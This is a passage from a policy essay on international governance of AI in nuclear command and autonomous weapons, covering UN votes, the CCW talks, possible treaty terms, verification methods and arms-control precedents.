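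The full Assembly adopted the resolution on December 1, 2025, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic and six nuclear-armed states: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

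The clearest American explanation concerns a companion resolution on military AI in general, which the US delegation said risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Klare thinks the American vote on nuclear command is consistent with this view. Japan, which abstained, said it had weighed the opportunities of AI against the risks.

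The British and French votes are more surprising, since the resolution quotes the two countries' own promise of human control. They may have voted as they did because the resolution goes further than their promise. The two governments had promised human involvement in actions *critical* to a decision, while the Assembly wanted human control and oversight of the whole command system. A government that let software route messages or combine sensor data by itself could believe it was keeping its promise and still worry about meeting the Assembly's demand.

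### How the American vote changed

The United States has become less willing to support UN texts on military AI. In 2023 it did not vote against a committee draft on autonomous weapons, according to UN records. In 2024 it voted for a resolution on military AI that only North Korea and Russia opposed in committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. In 2025 it voted against texts on both subjects. On October 29, 2026, it opposed another draft on autonomous weapons, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

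| Subject | Where and when | For | Against | Abstaining | Nuclear-armed opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | India, Russia |
| Military AI | Committee, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 | North Korea, Russia |
| Military AI | Full Assembly, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Autonomous weapons | Full Assembly, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
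| AI in nuclear command | Full Assembly, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Autonomous weapons | Committee, 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Britain and France opposed only the resolution on nuclear command. They seem willing to let the UN discuss military AI in general, but not set terms for their nuclear forces.

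The 2025 resolution on military AI led to three days of informal talks among states in Geneva in 2026. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called them inconclusive.

### Voluntary rules for armed forces

In February 2023, the United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a set of voluntary rules. Among other things, governments that endorse it are supposed to test their systems, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Each government judges for itself whether it complies.

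The first draft of the declaration included the same promise about "informing and executing" nuclear decisions that the United States, Britain and France had made in 2022, but the current version does not. The deletion removed a standard that other nuclear states could have adopted later, although it made little immediate difference because most of the countries that endorsed the declaration have no nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, diplomatic work on the declaration has stalled under the second Trump administration.

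A separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), has also lost support. China endorsed the joint declaration at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. More than 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed the declaration at the second, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in La Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the final document, *Pathways to Action*. Hiebert reports that the United States, China, Russia and Israel declined.

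That document was meant to put the principles of the first two summits into practice. It drew on a report by an expert commission, which had recommended that AI programs never be able to authorize a nuclear strike. Support may have fallen because the commitments were becoming more specific. For the United States, though, the change of government between the second and third summits is a simpler explanation.

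### Autonomous weapons and the word "negotiate"

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 members. Members can add a protocol for each kind of weapon, and a protocol binds only the states that join it. The most encouraging precedent is the 1995 protocol that banned blinding lasers before armies had begun to use them. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. It does not cover nuclear command.

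In September 2026 the CCW's expert group adopted a list of elements for a future agreement. The International Committee of the Red Cross had welcomed a draft in August, writing in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the elements reflected "areas of convergence" among the members. According to 日本時事新聞, the elements would require armed forces to keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, duration and area of operation, and be able to switch them off where feasible. Armed forces would also have to guard against biased data and automation bias.

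The experts did not count a weapon as autonomous if the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and time. That excludes most of the reported uses of AI in the Iran war, even if officers had little time to check each target.

The Red Cross later objected that the experts had mostly restated general principles of existing law. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and another on those whose behavior nobody can predict. The second ban had wide support, but the experts left it out of their final text.

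The convention's members met in Geneva from November 16, 2026, to decide what to do with these elements. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account from a treaty supporter's point of view. A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon, the draft called for a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

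The expert group has ten days of meetings in each of 2027 and 2028 to write an "instrument". The group will then recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Austria, Mexico and five other states had wanted 25 days of meetings in 2027 alone and a draft protocol by the end of that year. The United States had wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029.

The American delegation argued that governments could apply a non-binding document at once, without waiting for ratification, and revise it as technology changed. It also said that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The point about ratification is fair, because protocols can take years to come into force. But the claim that governments could apply the document at once is hard to reconcile with a plan that would have taken three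 years to produce a first version.

At a UN arms conference, Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Most governments there answered that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though JURIST more cautiously describes these states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. CNA's *AI arms safety* (2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents.

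Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted that members had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Thöni is right that the group has moved from listing elements to writing a full text. But the group has to adopt its recommendation by consensus as well, so the United States or Russia can still block a binding protocol in 2028.

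Consensus among so many states is hard to reach even when nearly all agree. If each of the 128 members independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting a text, all would accept it only 28 percent of the time. Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to write it somewhere else, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s. They could then agree on stronger rules, but probably without the countries that build the most advanced weapons. 日本時事新聞 raises this objection, arguing that a protocol Japan joined without its neighbors would restrict only Japan.

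### The end of New START and the treaties that remain

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on February 5, 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 800 launchers and bombers, and up to 18 inspections a year of the other side's forces. Inspections had already ended in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

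The treaty did not cover AI, but a government that fears a rival could use AI to find its missiles may want more warheads, and no legal limit now prevents it from adding them. It also has no inspection reports to check its fears against. Neither country had rapidly built up its forces by July 2026, when the Arms Control Association estimated that each still had fewer than 800 launchers.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty still requires its members to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith. Its 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. According to Kimball, the five nuclear powers that belong to the treaty forced the removal of every passage that would have committed them to begin such negotiations.

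The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons goes further and forbids its members to have, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It had 74 members in October 2025. Its first review conference was scheduled for November 30 to December 4, 2026, in New York. Karim reported that at a forum just before it, the Hiroshima survivor Setsuko Thurlow criticized Japan's government for not attending. The conference's decisions could not bind any nuclear-armed state, because none has joined the treaty.

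The binding agreement most relevant to AI in nuclear command may be the 1971 Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War. The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to guard against accidental or unauthorized use of their nuclear weapons, and to notify the other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement has no end date, and Russia inherited the Soviet obligations. These duties apply whether a faulty chip or a language model causes a false alarm. But each side has to improve its safeguards only "as it deems necessary", and China is not a party.

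### How much the promises bind anyone

International law can sometimes hold a state to a promise made outside a treaty. In 1974, the International Court of Justice ruled that public statements by French leaders had legally committed France to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because the leaders had intended to bind their country. The published promises about AI in nuclear command show no such intention. Governments describe them as policies or affirmations and remain free to change them.

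States also seem to face little political penalty for changing course. The United States endorsed the summit declaration in Seoul but declined to sign the one in La Coruña less than two years later. In 2025 it opposed a UN resolution much like the one it had supported in 2024. No other government publicly punished it for either reversal.

Compliance with the nuclear promises is also weak evidence that they work, since Singer's argument implies that leaders would keep control of launch decisions without them. A promise about warning or analysis would be a better test, because governments want to use AI for those tasks. The promise by the United States, Britain and France covers them, but it is too vague for an outsider to tell what would break it.

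### The case for non-binding norms

Still, promises without legal force have sometimes changed what nuclear states do. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missiles, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships and take its bombers off alert. Mikhail Gorbachev responded within days with similar measures. Neither side signed a treaty or agreed to inspections, yet together they withdrew thousands of warheads. American officials later complained that Russia had not carried out everything it promised.

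The same approach could help in a situation like the stag hunt, where states mainly need assurance about each other. States could provide some of that assurance by repeating statements in the same words and then visibly changing their practice. This would help much less in a prisoner's dilemma.

Norms can also work inside a government. An official who wants to keep a person in the warning process can point to the president's public promise, and a legislator can try to write it into law. Congress wrote part of the American promise into law but left out the part about informing a decision.

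The UN resolution on nuclear command could have a similar effect over a longer period. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) argues that the resolution created an important platform for further talks, even though every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained. The Assembly also put the subject on its agenda for the following year, so these states would have to keep explaining their positions. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Indian think tank ORF, is more skeptical, arguing that rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states limit what the resolution can achieve.

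The 1991 withdrawals are an encouraging precedent, but conditions were unusually good. The Cold War was ending, and both governments worried about who would control Soviet warheads if the Soviet Union broke apart. Each could also see some of what the other was doing, since satellites can photograph bombers on a runway. Satellites could not verify a commitment to have warning officers check the raw data before passing on what the software reports.

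## What a binding agreement would contain and how it could be checked

A binding agreement would have to be much more specific than these promises, because no inspector can check whether a government is being "responsible". Negotiators would also have to choose which dangers to address. Even with a ban on launch by machines, a president who believed a false report could still order a launch. Giving the president more time to decide could reduce that risk, but it would not protect a civilian whom a drone mistakes for a soldier.

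### Terms for nuclear forces

Kimball proposed the fullest set of terms and presented most of them to the Nobel laureates' meeting in July 2026. The table also includes fail-safe reviews and a ban on cyber operations against NC3.

| Term | Danger it addresses | What it would leave untouched |
|---|---|---|
| No automated launch | A machine starts a nuclear war by itself | False warnings and bad advice that lead a person to order a launch |
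| Limits on AI in warning and option-making | A leader acts on a false alarm or a slanted list of options | AI in ordinary intelligence work that reaches the same leader |
| Technical barriers ("firebreaks") | An error passes from program to program until forces move | An error that a person believes and passes on |
| Longer decision times | A leader launches before anyone can check the warning | A leader who has time but wrong information |
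| No cyber operations against NC3 | A state mistakes a hacked system for the start of an attack | Bombs, drones and accidents that damage the same system |
| Fail-safe reviews | Hidden faults in a state's own systems | Dangers that come from a rival's systems |
| Reports and independent audits | Rivals assume the worst about each other's secret programs | Whatever a state leaves out of its reports |

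A ban on automated launch would be the easiest term to agree on. Singer, in AI Frontiers, thinks Biden and Xi easily agreed on human control in 2024 because neither would ever have considered the alternative. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) argues that keeping AI from taking control of a launch does little to reduce the real risk of an unintended one. But the ban might matter more in the future. The head of Russia's missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision was "currently impractical" (quoted in Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*), and a treaty would still bind his successors if it became practical.

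Some officials from countries without nuclear weapons object for another reason, which is that a rule about human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate. According to Su and colleagues, this concern led to the removal of the sentence on nuclear weapons from the American declaration on military AI in 2023. Negotiators could probably address it by adding that the rule does not make any use of nuclear weapons lawful.

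Kimball proposes fairly narrow limits on AI in warning and option-making. In his July remarks, which the Arms Control Association published, he accepted that software may assist early warning but wanted it physically disconnected from launch authority. He would also keep AI from selecting targets, both in peacetime war plans and during a nuclear war. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) goes further and proposes that states either ban AI advice on nuclear strategy or constrain it tightly. A complete ban would be hard to apply, since staff who use language models for everyday writing may not know which sentences count as advice. Physical disconnection stops a program from sending a launch order, but a person can still pass on the program's mistake, as an analyst did with the chatbot's report about the Chinese ship.

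Firebreaks are meant to stop errors that no person has approved. Suppose a program that watches for missile tests can notify analysts but can't change the alert level of bombers. That change requires codes from two officers at a terminal with no connection to the program. If the program malfunctions and sends the command, the alert level stays the same and the attempt is recorded. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a joint project with the Arms Control Association and a Berkeley laboratory to develop a list of such measures, try them in tabletop exercises and ask specialists whether they would suit countries other than the United States. Su and colleagues suggest a shutdown mechanism for AI in the nuclear domain. But any barrier that can block a mistaken order might also block a genuine one, and an enemy who learned to trigger the shutdown could disable a state's forces.

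Kimball wants nuclear states to give leaders more time by abandoning plans for prompt retaliation and agreeing that the sole purpose of their weapons is to deter nuclear attack. Other states could not see whether a promise not to launch on warning was being kept, because the same crews would stay on duty beside the same missiles. States could make the change visible by storing warheads away from the missiles, so that launching would take hours. In a crisis, however, each side might rush to put its warheads back, fearing that the other would finish first.

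A ban on cyber operations against NC3 has a partial precedent. In a 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's command networks in ways that could harm people or equipment. Today the main difficulty is espionage. An intruder who is only reading messages may have the same access as one preparing to block them, and no nuclear power is likely to stop spying on its rivals' forces. A ban on sabotage alone would be more realistic, but a state that found an intruder in its warning network during a crisis would still have to guess whether the intruder meant to spy or to sabotage.

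In a fail-safe review, a state looks for ways its own nuclear systems could go wrong. Su and colleagues recommend that reviews like the American one of 2022 cover failures of AI models and threats to information security. A treaty could require each state to carry out a review every few years and confirm that it had done so, without publishing the faults it found. Kimball also wants military officials to report regularly on their AI tools to a standing group of experts, with independent audits. No nuclear state would let a rival's auditors into its command bunkers. Auditors cleared by the state itself could make its systems safer but would do much less to reassure anyone abroad.

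### Prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest

For conventional weapons, many governments support a "two-tier" approach. As the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes it, states would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrict all others.

The ICRC's draft rule on targeting people would ban any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording very close to the definition in the 1997 landmine treaty. A drone that searches a forest for soldiers would therefore be illegal, as anti-personnel mines are under that treaty. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic fighting in which such a weapon would not pose a serious risk to civilians or to wounded or surrendering soldiers.

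The remaining autonomous weapons could attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. They couldn't attack civilian objects in temporary military use. A bus that an army borrows to move troops becomes a lawful target, but it may be carrying ordinary passengers again by the time a drone finds it. The rule would still permit a machine to kill the people inside a tank. Owuamanam (2026), a humanitarian worker and Jesuit, argues that no machine should select and attack a human being without meaningful human control, and compares such weapons to poison, whose users can't control whom it kills.

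GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from the expert group in Geneva, contains more detailed restrictions. States should limit how many attacks a weapon can make by itself, and a weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person's involvement, including by learning during the operation. But Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) points out that the draft does not prohibit weapons that lack human control. It only lists measures that states "should" take to ensure control, so a state that built a weapon without such control would not break a ban, though it might be ignoring a recommendation. Even the two-tier structure may not survive, since delegates removed the words "prohibitions and restrictions" from the group's new mandate in November, as Løvold reported.

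### A sample clause and how to evade it

Governments disagree even about what to call the role people should keep in the use of these weapons. At the expert group's talks in March 2026, the American delegation refused to accept "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to WILPF, a women's peace organization. The working draft uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Either phrase would let each state decide how much human involvement is enough.

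Suppose negotiators wrote something stricter for nuclear weapons:

> No Party shall launch a nuclear weapon unless a person with lawful authority has reviewed the available information and approved the launch.

A state could obey this clause to the letter and still leave the decision to a machine. In January, its president could review all the available information and sign an approval that takes effect whenever the sensors register an attack. If lawyers objected, the state could give an officer a button and a screen that reads "attack confirmed". That one line from one program would be all the available information, and the officer could review it in two seconds. Because the clause covers only the launch itself, the state could also automate everything before it, such as sending mobile missiles out of their bases. A rival that saw the missiles move might fire first.

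A better version would require the person to approve that particular launch after the warning arrived, with evidence from a source independent of the warning software, at least five minutes to consider it, and freedom to refuse without punishment. This would rule out the president's signature in January and the officer's two-second review. A determined state could still pretend that two programs trained on the same images were independent.

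The better version of the clause would also be harder to get governments to sign. A president might have less than five minutes to respond to a launch from a nearby submarine, so the clause would forbid launch on warning in the case where supporters of that policy think it matters most. Governments sign vague wording more readily because it permits what they already plan to do, while each detail that makes evasion harder gives some government a reason to refuse.

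### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

Inspectors can verify limits on missiles partly because they can measure missiles. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a Soviet missile called the SS-20, which looked much like the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how specialists told the two apart with a radiation detector. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one, so they gave off neutrons in different patterns. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent, because no instrument can reliably detect a harmful decision before a program makes it.

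Even inspecting a weapon may not show whether it complies, since autonomy might be "just a setting", as Lawfare notes. A drone that may lawfully attack tanks could attack people if its owner loaded a different target list. An inspector who approves the drone's software can't know what it will be running an hour later. Software can also be copied in minutes without removing the original, whereas building a missile takes a factory and months of work.

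Governments also have good reason to keep inspectors away from the software. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that access that reassures a rival can also show it where to attack. A foreign engineer who studied a target-recognition program could learn what camouflage fools it, and one who studied warning software could learn how to hide or fake a launch. This problem is small for missile silos, which satellites can count, but much greater for biology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons and may contain trade secrets unrelated to any of them.

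Daley describes a vicious circle in agreements to limit the training of large AI models, and it seems to fit weapons agreements too. A state that fears spying restricts inspectors' access, which leaves its rival unsure whether it is complying. Critics of the agreement in the rival state then demand more intrusive inspections, which increase the first state's fear of spying. Daley proposes designing checks that provide evidence of compliance without exposing the secrets around it. The radiation detector used under the INF Treaty did this quite well, since inspectors could use it to tell the missiles apart without opening them.

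Scher and Thiergart (2024) are fairly hopeful about verification. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they find that many ideal technical checks are not yet feasible, but that physical access, such as inspections of data centers, can often replace them. States refuse physical access to their nuclear command systems, however. In *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, the Federation of American Scientists warns that countries may have no means of verifying human control of each other's nuclear weapons.

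### Possible checks and their limits

| Check | What it could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Written procedures | That the rules require a person's approval and leave time for it | That officers follow the rules in a crisis |
| Exercises | That officers can question the software and sometimes do | How they would act in a real war, or when no observers are present |
| Logs | Who approved an attack, when, and what was on the screen | Whether the person thought about it, or whether other attacks went unrecorded |
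| Hardware inspections | Whether AI chips are present and what they connect to | What the software will do, or what exists at a site nobody inspected |
| Declarations | What a state is willing to put on record | What it left out |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden programs and everyday practice | That no violation exists when nobody comes forward |

Logs are the most promising check for conventional weapons. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, argues that secure records can help prove that a person controlled an attack by an armed drone or other uncrewed vehicle. To protect its secrets, an army could keep the records and give inspectors only a cryptographic hash of each one, a short string of characters computed from the record. Changing even one letter of the record would change the hash. If an attack were disputed, the army would show inspectors only the record of that attack, and they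 would recompute the hash to confirm that nobody had altered it.

Inspectors could also check a random sample of the attack records. Suppose an army makes 1,000 drone attacks in a month, 20 of them without human approval. Inspectors who open 50 records have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one violation, and those who open 100 have about an 88 percent chance. But a hash only proves that a record hasn't changed since the army submitted it. If the software wrote "approved by operator" after every attack, whether or not anyone had approved it, the hashes would still match.

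Hardware inspections suit nuclear forces better. CSET's *AI Verification* proposes that inspectors look for AI chips and trace which parts of a system they control. If a launch console has no such chips and no cable to a computer that has them, inspectors don't need to understand any code. Such inspections would be a good way to check Kimball's rule that warning software stay disconnected from launch authority, but they would not reveal whether officers believed everything the software reported. Simple programs can run on ordinary chips, so a crude automatic launch system might contain no AI hardware.

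Declarations make other evidence more useful, even though a state can lie in them. If a state declares that no AI takes part in its nuclear targeting and a satellite photograph, budget document or defector later suggests otherwise, its rivals can challenge a specific statement. Defectors have exposed violations that inspectors could not have found. In 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Soviet biological institute, fled to Britain and described a vast secret weapons program. A treaty could require states to protect people who report violations to an international body, though the governments most likely to cheat would be the least likely to comply.

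### When compliance pays

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, explain that many arms agreements include such checks because members fear that a violator would gain an advantage. The payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma make it possible to calculate how good the checks have to be. If its rival shows restraint, a state scores 3 by showing restraint and 4 by cheating. Let *q* be the chance that others detect the cheating and *P* the penalty, in points, if they do:

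- Comply: 3
- Cheat: 4 − *qP*

Complying is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 4 − *qP*, which means *qP* ≥ 1. The chance of detection times the penalty must be at least 1, the amount the state gains by cheating, and must exceed 1 for the state to prefer complying.

Inspectors sometimes wrongly accuse an honest state. If this happens with probability *f*, and the state suffers the same penalty, its score for complying falls to 3 − *fP*. The condition then becomes (*q* − *f*)*P* ≥ 1.

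| Chance of detecting a cheat | Penalty needed if inspectors never accuse an honest state | Penalty needed if they accuse an honest state 10 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 5 | 10 |
| 10% | 10 | No penalty is enough |

False accusations matter most when detection is poor, as it is likely to be for software. If inspectors accuse cheating and honest states equally often, a harsher penalty gives no state a reason to comply.

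Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. Three checks that each have a 30 percent chance of catching a violation, and that don't fail for the same reasons, would together catch it about 66 percent of the time. That would lower the necessary penalty from 3.3 points to about 1.5.

Somebody still has to impose the penalty. If a rival does so by ending its own restraint, a five-point penalty would take five rounds, and the rival would lose a point each round too. Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as more intrusive inspections or the loss of access to markets. A state might gladly accept these consequences if cheating could win it a war, because it would then gain far more than one point.

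In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that inspections and national intelligence should be enough to make cheating not worth the risk. They reason that any violation large enough to threaten another state's security would be large enough to notice, and that the benefits of a small one would be uncertain. This is plausible for a fleet of thousands of drones, but less so for nuclear command, where a single program in one bunker could matter more than the whole fleet.

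Governments also have to decide how much uncertainty they can accept, and technical experts can't make that decision for them. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments. The two sides never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to tell from earthquakes.

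### Lessons from three older agreements

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows that a ban may do little to restrain a state that nobody can inspect. It has no formal verification, and it did not stop the program that Pasechnik exposed. Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating a system of inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Fujimoto and Benz attribute the failure to three features of biology: governments and private companies are both involved, research skills have spread around the world, and most of the work has peaceful uses. Military AI has all three, and its software is also intangible and changes quickly. Political disputes over trade secrets and export controls also contributed to the failure. A right to inspect doesn't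 guarantee inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand inspections of suspicious sites at short notice, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that nobody has ever carried one out.

The INF Treaty was far more successful for most of its life. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and inspectors visited each other's bases and watched the gates of missile factories. The treaty banned all ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. This ban was broader than the nuclear danger required, but it meant that finding even one banned missile proved a violation. Negotiators could likewise ban all AI chips from launch equipment, even harmless ones, because inspectors could check for chips much more easily than for harmful software.

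Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the Trump administration withdrew from the treaty. Even a well-designed ban therefore needs checks that last as long as the ban, and members willing to repair it after a dispute.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement regulated how American and Soviet warships behaved, rather than limiting ships or weapons. The warships had been harassing each other, sometimes to the point of collision. The two navies agreed to keep a safe distance, to signal their intentions and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other. Their officers met every year to review complaints. No inspectors were necessary, because the crew of the other ship witnessed every violation. Dangerous incidents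 became less common but did not stop. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

Su and colleagues recommend this agreement as a model because rules about behavior avoid much of the difficulty of limiting capabilities. For example, states could agree to keep uncrewed vessels a fixed distance from each other's missile submarines, or autonomous drones away from early-warning radars. A radar crew can see a drone approaching without knowing anything about its software. But a navy that complained about a vessel following its submarine would reveal where the submarine was. Rules about behavior also don't work inside a command bunker, where a rival can't observe what happens.

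### If a rival cheats

Critics of arms control think rivals would sign such an agreement and secretly break it, leaving states that comply worse off. Fujimoto and Benz, who support arms control, concede that agreements on military AI may bring little security without credible verification.

How much undetected cheating matters depends on which term is broken. A state that keeps people in charge of its own launches loses little if a rival secretly hands the job to a machine, because a secret machine would not deter anyone and the state would still have avoided the risk of an accident in its own system. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) recommends self-imposed limits partly because international restrictions would be very hard to verify. Such limits are a sensible response to the fear of cheating, but they also weaken the case for a treaty, since states can adopt them alone.

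The objection is much stronger for conventional targeting. An army could keep its promise for years and then load forbidden software onto 10,000 drones overnight, before its rivals could respond. Limits on the drones themselves would help more than limits on their software, because an army can't build thousands of drones overnight. A withdrawal clause, which most arms treaties include, would also let honest states stop complying once they discovered the cheating, but it wouldn't restore what they had lost by then.

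### What restraint would give up

Restraint could also lead to deaths if it kept out software that prevents accidents. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* points to benefits of AI in planning, predictive maintenance and nuclear surety, the military's term for keeping the weapons safe, secure and under control. A treaty could help cause a war if it banned software that would have recognized a false alarm that tired officers believed.

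This is a strong objection to banning AI from nuclear systems altogether, but most of the terms in Kimball's list would still let software help with maintenance, training and judging whether an alarm is real. It couldn't choose targets or send commands to the weapons. The proposal to ban all AI advice on nuclear strategy would give up more, including programs that might identify a peaceful option the generals had missed.

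Negotiators could define the treaty's terms by task instead of technology. A treaty that banned "AI" from missile warning might either outlaw automated recognition that has worked for decades or lead to long disputes about which programs count. A rule that no single program may be the only source of a warning would avoid both problems. It would allow better software as soon as engineers built it, and officers would still have another source to check it against.
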